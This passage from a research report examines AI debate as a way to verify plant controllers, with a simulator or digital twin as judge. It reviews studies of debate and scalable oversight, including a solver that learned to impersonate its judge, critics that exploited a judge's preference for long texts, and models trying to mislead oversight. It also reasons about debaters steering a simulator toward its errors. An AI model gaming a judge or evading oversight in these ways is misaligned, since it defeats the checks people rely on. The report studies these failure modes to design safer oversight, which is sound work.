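
Under the main theorem, an honest prover can expect to gain at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any estimator if the argument has $d$ levels, is stable and consists of claims the prover can answer. Against a dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average gain close to $1/\rho^{d+1}$ times the share of questions it answers correctly. With three levels, $1/\rho^{d+1}$ is 1/256 for $\rho=4$ and 1 in 100 million for $\rho=100$, which would be very hard to detect in training. The estimator's computing effort also includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ parts per level. This factor is 512 for three parts but about a billion for ten, so the claim that the estimator needs little more effort than the prover holds only for small $q$. The July 2026 version also corrects the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability incorrectly.

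For a plant, the main limitation is that the theorem treats the answers at the last level as the truth. If a simulator gives those answers, a successful debate would establish only what follows from the simulator. For example, if the last level asks whether the yield at 375 K is 90 percent and the simulator wrongly confirms it, the prover wins with a false claim even though the theorem holds.

### Experiments with people and language models as judges

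A limited search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no experiment in which AI systems debated with a physical simulator as the judge. The nearest designs have no opposing side. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* describes separate language-model agents that observe how evenly a simulated mixture has blended, propose new settings and apply them, but they all work towards the same goal. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, a twin checks the proposed actions, but no second agent argues against them. The experiments on debate used text, code or puzzles, with people or language models as judges.

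The most relevant study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), tested whether debate protects a judge from a system trained to satisfy it. The researchers trained a language model on competition mathematics, with rewards from a weaker judge model that stayed fixed throughout. In the ordinary set-up, the judge saw only the proposed solution. In the debate set-up, the trained model also wrote a critique of each solution. The judge voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted its answer, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement.

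Without a critic, rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. The solver learned to write passages that impersonated the judge or the critic, and about 90 percent of its solutions contained them when training was 30 percent complete. With a critic, the judge's decisions stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak of 74.7 percent, which was only slightly higher than the peak of 72.6 percent without one. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent.

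However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, critiques grew longer, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long texts. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained with debate will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. They also told some critics to confirm correct solutions, but late in training these critics rarely did so, because only attacks earned a reward. A critic of plant controllers would have the same incentive to attack good controllers.

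A physical simulator wouldn't favour long texts, but it also couldn't use most of what made the critiques valuable. The critic succeeded partly by pointing out steps that the solver had skipped, which the judge could then check. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for convincing the judge of the true answer. The critic improved slowly, although one trained only to classify solutions learned to do so accurately. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent. A simulator is consistent, but no critique can change its forecast.

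Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when a critic helps a judge. They tested five pairs of models in which the debaters were stronger than the judge, using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One debater proposed a solution and argued for it, and in the debate version a critic agreed or disagreed. The researchers scored the judge by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions.

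| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

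In the three pairs that improved, the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and it rejected about as many correct ones as before. A plant's owner would want this kind of improvement, because accepting a wrong solution corresponds to a false pass. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of repeating them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

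The most useful objections were concrete, such as an input that makes a program give the wrong output. Anyone can run the program itself on that input. A scenario that overheats a simulated reactor seems similar, but it runs only on a model of the reactor.

When a person decides, as in an open challenge, the outcome depends on how well people follow technical arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analysed 507 decisions by people recruited online. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technical developments, and about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI expert argued for one of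 the statements instead, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Debate helped, but 57.6 percent is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Process engineers would presumably do better on a reactor than members of the public did on unfamiliar science. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Language models gave mixed results as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 percent but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Panels of seven models were no more accurate than panels of three. Among seven-member panels, discussion helped those made up of different models and slightly harmed those made up of copies of one model. This fits the earlier finding that extra simulators add little if they share their errors.

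Carro and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that dishonest debaters can win if the judge's errors are systematic. A simulator's fixed errors are systematic.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as the supervised system becomes increasingly more capable than its supervisor. They had language models of different abilities play four games in which one side tried to escape or mislead oversight. They rated the models on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to win about 1 game in 11. In debates about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no more successful at misleading them. On another set of questions, the ability of the judge or debater made little difference.

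They then calculated the chance of success for a chain of supervisors, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. For a total gap of 400 points, the chance that every step succeeds was 51.7 percent for debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 percent for the other three games. The chances were lower for larger gaps. Debate did best, but Engels and colleagues mention a much stricter standard, the American limit for nuclear reactors, which is less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation.

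Their result is partly encouraging, because judges improved as they became more capable. An owner who uses a language model as the judge gets some of that improvement with each new generation of models. A digital twin's forecasts improve only when engineers correct its equations or give it better data, however capable the debaters become.

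## Whether debaters would steer a simulation to its errors

When a digital twin decides a debate, a critic wins with any scenario in which the twin shows the controller failing, whether the plant would really fail or the twin is mistaken. An advocate wins with any controller whose failures the twin doesn't show. Both sides may therefore do best where the twin is wrong. The argument that they would take the debate there has four premises:

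1. The twin is wrong in some of the conditions that the debaters may simulate.
2. The debaters can find those conditions.
3. The twin's output settles who wins.
4. The honest side can't prove, within the rules, that the output is wrong.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, raises the same worry about human judges. People might answer only a small share of ordinary questions wrongly, but trained debaters could concentrate on strange questions that people mostly get wrong. Nobody seems to have tested this argument with a physical simulator, so the following examples are reasoning, not findings, and their numbers are invented.

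### False failures and false passes

Suppose a controller is sound, but the twin wrongly shows it failing in 10 of 1,000 possible scenarios, and one failure is enough to reject it. If the owner runs 50 scenarios at random, the chance of hitting at least one of the ten is about 40 percent, since $1-0.99^{50}=0.395$. A critic skilled enough to find one of the ten will get the sound controller rejected every time.

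Another controller would fail in 30 of the 1,000 scenarios in the real world. The twin shows 20 of these failures and misses 10, so a critic can win with any of the 20. The developers then train the controller in the twin until it passes every simulated scenario. This removes the 20 visible failures, but the training doesn't reward removing the 10 hidden ones. The critic can no longer win, even if it knows about the hidden failures.

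In that case the plant is still safer than before, with 10 failures instead of 30. But optimization can also add hidden failures, as when the optimizer moved the reactor to 375 K. If it added 40, the controller would still win every debate even though the plant would fail in 50 scenarios.

Together, these effects can let an unsound controller trained in the twin beat a sound one developed elsewhere. Training in the twin removes false failures too, because the developers can't tell them from real ones. The unsound controller then has no visible failures left, while the sound one still has its false failures.

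Even so, a critic can make a pass more informative. Suppose the twin's errors in forecasting the peak temperature are independent across scenarios and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The table shows how often two controllers would pass.

| Controller | Passes 50 random scenarios | Passes against a critic that searches all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sound: 3 °C below the limit in every scenario | 93% | 26% |
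| Unsound: the same, but 1 °C above the limit in one scenario | 90% | 4% |

If half of all candidate controllers are sound, 51 percent of those that pass the random tests are sound, compared with 86 percent of those that survive the critic. But the critic also rejects three-quarters of the sound ones. Relaxing the limit in the twin by 1 °C would let 97 percent of sound controllers survive, but also 48 percent of unsound ones.

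These figures depend on the errors varying independently between scenarios. Random errors of this kind make a critic too harsh. But if the twin leaves out the cause of the one real failure and forecasts the usual 3 °C margin in that scenario, the critic has no failure to find, and the unsound controller survives as often as the sound one.

### Scenarios replayed in a second simulator

The nearest evidence comes from tests of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Engineers often use a search program that keeps changing a simulated scenario to bring the car closer to an accident. A critic would do much the same, although these tests have no advocate to respond.

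Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, used two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to test a system that warns drivers about pedestrians. A search in each simulator varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed, and produced 400 scenarios, all collisions or near misses. The team called a scenario unsafe if the system also failed to detect the pedestrian. They then replayed each scenario in the other simulator.

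| Where the search ran | Unsafe scenarios found | Still unsafe in the other simulator | Safe scenarios found | Unsafe in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) | 171 | 38 (22%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) | 164 | 0 |

A critic that found its objections in PreScan would lose two-thirds of them if it had to repeat them in Pro-SiVIC, but one that started in Pro-SiVIC would lose only a tenth in PreScan. The simulators disagreed even though the scene was simple, a straight road without buildings or shadows. In 106 of the 151 PreScan failures that did not recur in Pro-SiVIC, the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close, because the two programs moved them differently.

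The results don't show which simulator was right, but in both, every scenario with the car at 72 km/h or more was unsafe. An owner could therefore ask a critic to name a range of conditions in which the controller fails, instead of a single scenario. This would remove isolated false failures, but not an error that covers a whole range, such as the reactor's missing side reaction.

In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) searched for roads on which three lane-keeping systems would leave their lane. Searching in a single simulator generally found the most failures, but on average only 47 percent of them could be reproduced in other simulators. When they ran every road in two simulators at once and favoured failures that appeared in both, the share rose to 70 percent.

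The gain depended on the pair of simulators. With the pair BeamNG and Donkey, 99 percent of the failures held up for one lane-keeping system and 98 percent for another, but only 25 percent for the third. An owner who had tested the pair on only the first two systems would have trusted it far too much on the third.

These figures support the idea that a search can find conditions in which a simulator's verdict is unreliable, but they don't show that verdicts are less reliable in those conditions than in ones chosen at random. Borg and colleagues, for example, replayed only scenarios found by a search, so their figures don't compare those failures with failures from random scenarios.

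In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) compared simple, fast driving simulators with detailed, slow ones, and found that the simple simulators missed failures the detailed ones showed more often than they raised false ones. The two kinds agreed on 78.5 percent of scenarios for one self-driving system and 62.3 percent for another, but mostly on safe ones. Both reported a failure in only 1.7 percent of all cases.

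In one of the tests, a slower vehicle cut into the self-driving car's lane. Searches in the simple simulator ran about 610 scenarios each and found no failure that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches in the detailed simulator ran about 320 scenarios each and found an average of 129 failures. A critic limited to the simple simulator would have had no valid objection to a car that often failed in the detailed one.

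### From the simulator to a test track

Comparing simulators can't show which of their failures are real. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested simulated scenarios on a track with a real self-driving car. The car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The team simulated 1,294 versions and classed 2 percent as unsafe because the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres.

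They then ran seven versions on the track, with a dummy in place of the pedestrian. The two that had failed in simulation were unsafe in 5 of 8 runs, and in one of those the car hit the dummy. The five that had passed in simulation were safe in 14 of 15 runs. The simulated failures were clearly worth investigating, but with only eight runs, the real rate of unsafe runs could be anywhere from about 24 to 91 percent, even if the runs were independent.

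In the single false pass, the simulator forecast a minimum distance of 5.85 metres, but the real minimum was 1.94 metres. Only one other passing version had a larger forecast, so there was no reason in the forecast to doubt the pass. However, the team had chosen this version as a marginal case because it was similar to versions that failed in simulation. A critic could likewise point out that scenarios close to a passing one fail. One case is too little to show how often such a warning would be right.

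*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey, warns that false failures lead engineers to pursue faults in the simulator instead of the car. In a debate, a false failure would do more harm, because the controller would lose before any engineer investigated the failure.

### When an opponent can expose an error

One reply to the steering argument is that, in a debate where one side's win is the other's loss, each debater has a reason to expose any error the other exploits to change the result. The advocate gains by showing that a failure counted against a sound controller is false, and the critic gains by revealing a hidden failure that would let an unsound controller pass. Whether this incentive helps depends on what the harmed side knows and what it is allowed to show.

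Some errors leave evidence inside the simulator. If a failure comes from time steps that are too long, as with Karl Sims's swimming creatures, the advocate can ask for the same run with steps half as long. If the failure disappears, the advocate has shown that the step length caused it, without any data from the plant. A debater can also check whether a run creates energy or mass from nothing. For such errors, the premise that the honest side can't prove its case is false.

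Simulation errors can also vary between runs of the same scenario. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1 to 5 percent of simulated driving tests gave different verdicts when repeated. A critic could exploit this by running a scenario until it fails. If a scenario fails by accident in 1 run out of 20, a critic that runs it 50 times has a 92 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. The rules should set the number of runs in advance and count all the results.

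Shorter time steps and repeated runs won't reveal a process the twin omits, such as the second reactor's side reaction. The critic there needs another source of information or a judge that will accept an argument about the twin. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* argues that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognizes it as one. A twin can't recognize its own flaws, so the owner has to write rules for challenges or let a person or an AI model decide each challenge.

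A second simulator is one possible source of information. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) tested lane-keeping systems in two general-purpose driving simulators and reported a failure only when both agreed. This method predicted failures in a third simulator, a digital twin of a small electric car, better than either simulator did alone. The study used the twin in place of the real car, so it doesn't show how well the method predicts failures on a road.

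In a debate, requiring a failure to appear in both simulators would protect sound controllers from many false failures, but it would also help unsound ones. In the *SimFusion* comparison, this rule would have thrown out most of the failures that the detailed simulators found. An owner who fears accidents could instead investigate any failure in either simulator without automatically rejecting the controller.

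*Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) describes a way to do the first part of such an investigation with little computing time. The method searches for failures in a fast, inaccurate simulator, then uses each one as the starting point for a search in an accurate simulator. Failures that exist only in the fast simulator are quick to reject. The method is better at removing false failures than at finding hidden ones, because it can't start from a failure that doesn't occur in the fast simulator.

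Carro and colleagues mention that a more diverse jury might help when a judge's errors are systematic. For a plant, that would mean using simulators built from different information.

### Rules for challenging the twin

A critic that can't prove a forecast wrong may still be able to show that nothing supports it. For the second reactor at 375 K, the critic could point out that no plant data lie near the run, and a judge could check this even if the critic didn't know about the side reaction.

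This works well when few variables matter. A plant that records its state once a minute for ten years has about 5.3 million records. If ten variables matter and engineers divide the range of each into ten bands, there are 10 billion combinations, and the records can cover at most 0.05 percent of them. Almost every run would lie far from the data, and a critic could object to any controller. The owner has to decide before the debate which variables count and how far from the data a run may lie.

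Ideally, the measure of distance would also predict the twin's errors. *SimFusion*, a partial example, ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator and trained a program to predict from a scenario's settings whether the two would agree. The best versions of the program scored between 0.75 and 0.87 on an accuracy scale from 0 to 1. For one test, the score fell from 0.87 to 0.74 in a small check during the search itself, possibly because the search moved to unfamiliar scenarios. A plant's owner could train a similar program on comparisons between the twin and the plant, but debaters might then search for the program's errors too.

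A simulation run close to the data can also be wrong, as happened with the optimizers in the vinyl acetate study. The objection about missing data is therefore a stronger reason to doubt a forecast than its absence is to trust one.

The next question is who should win when neither side can prove its case. Let $p$ be the probability that the controller would really fail in the disputed conditions, $A$ the cost of accepting a controller that fails, and $L$ the cost of rejecting one that doesn't. Accepting the controller has the lower expected cost if $pA<(1-p)L$, which gives

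$$p<\frac{L}{A+L}.$$

Suppose that rejecting a sound controller costs £500,000 in lost output. If a failure would cause a £50 million accident, the owner should accept the controller only if the probability of failure is below about 1 percent, so the advocate should have to produce the evidence. If a failure would only spoil a £50,000 batch, the owner should accept the controller as long as that probability is below about 91 percent, so the critic should have to produce the evidence.

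The burden of proof can also depend on whether a run lies inside the validated region. The twin's forecast could stand there unless somebody refutes it. Outside the region, a simulated pass would not rule out a serious danger from the controller, but a simulated failure would be a reason to investigate. This stops an advocate from winning with a forecast that nobody has checked. It also brings back the drawback of confinement, because a controller with a better strategy outside the region has to wait for evidence.

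The simulator has to be validated for the kind of claim being debated. Engineers in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, said that a simulator good enough for testing a car's planning might be unsuitable for testing its sensors. A debater who used a simulator validated only for planning to win a point about cameras would be exploiting the same kind of gap.

Vehicle regulators have taken up a similar idea. A United Nations forum adopted Regulation 185 on automated driving systems in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. The regulation requires credible testing methods, including simulation and track tests, according to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*. In the European Commission's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to clarify a draft of the regulation, an assessor chooses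 scenarios for confirmatory tests and may consider the manufacturer's safety claims. Under the proposal, simulated tests should stay within the scope and capability of the simulation tools. The assessor thus resembles a critic who may not take the simulator beyond its known limits.

UK AISI proposes a different rule for a judge that is usually right but makes errors in unknown places. The critic may overrule the judge's answers to a small share of questions, for example 1 percent. If both debaters had unlimited ability, the advocate would win only with an argument that holds up no matter which of the judge's answers, up to that share, are wrong.

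The rule works for a twin when the claim is about an average. Suppose a controller averages a yield of 82 percent over 1,000 simulated days. If the critic may overrule ten of those days and sets their yields to zero, the average falls to about 81.2 percent, and the controller would still pass if the pass mark were 81. But a claim that the tank doesn't overheat in any of 1,000 scenarios would always lose, because the critic could overrule one forecast and declare a failure.

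A comment on the post raises a similar objection. If the critic chooses which answers to overrule after seeing the question, it can pick the few that matter. Letting the advocate instead discard ten simulated failures would clear the sound controller with ten false failures, but it would also clear an unsound one with ten real failures, because a fixed allowance for error can't distinguish false failures from real ones.

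The post also points out that a 1 percent error rate on ordinary questions may be very different from a 1 percent error rate on the questions debaters ask. In the example with ten false failures, the twin is wrong in 1 percent of all scenarios but in every scenario the skilled critic chooses. The owner can at least record those scenarios and check the twin against the plant in each one. If the engineers then correct the twin, the critics will probably look for errors elsewhere, and each new round will need more plant tests.

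### Disputes that need a measurement

Another reply to the steering argument is to let debaters call for a measurement on the plant. This works best when the measurement is safe, its result is clear and few disputes need one.

In the track tests by Fremont and colleagues, about eight people spent half a day setting up a single scenario and another half-day on around 25 runs. A critic that could demand a track test for each of 1,000 scenarios would halt development. The owner therefore has to limit the number of tests or penalize debaters when a test goes against them.

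A single run may not settle a dispute either. On the track, repeated runs of one version of the scenario gave minimum distances from about 3 to 14 metres. If a scenario is unsafe in five runs out of eight, a single run will look safe 37.5 percent of the time, while three independent runs will all look safe only about 5 percent of the time. The debaters should agree beforehand on the number of runs and what each result would mean, because otherwise the loser will ask for another run.

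Engineers can sometimes measure the disputed part without staging the whole accident. The dummy let Fremont and colleagues observe a collision without hurting anyone. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) used a small physical car to compare pure simulation, two kinds of test that mix real and simulated parts, and fully real driving. The comparison showed whether particular failures did not carry over because of the car's movement, its sensors or its behaviour. A reactor's owner could connect the real coolant valve to simulated chemistry if the debate depended on how fast the valve opens.

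Experiments still cannot settle some disputes. Suppose a critic's run shows a runaway reaction after the cooling fails at full output, and the advocate says the twin exaggerates the heat. Laboratory tests on a small sample could narrow the disagreement, but nobody can safely test how the heat would spread through the full-size tank.

In such a case, the critic may well have steered the twin to a false failure, and the owner can't tell. Trusting the advocate could kill people. The owner can instead refuse the controller, which would reduce output, or add an emergency system whose protection doesn't depend on the disputed forecast. A missed failure is harder to guard against, because if the twin shows no runaway and the critic can't say why it should, the owner gets no warning from the debate that the emergency system is needed.
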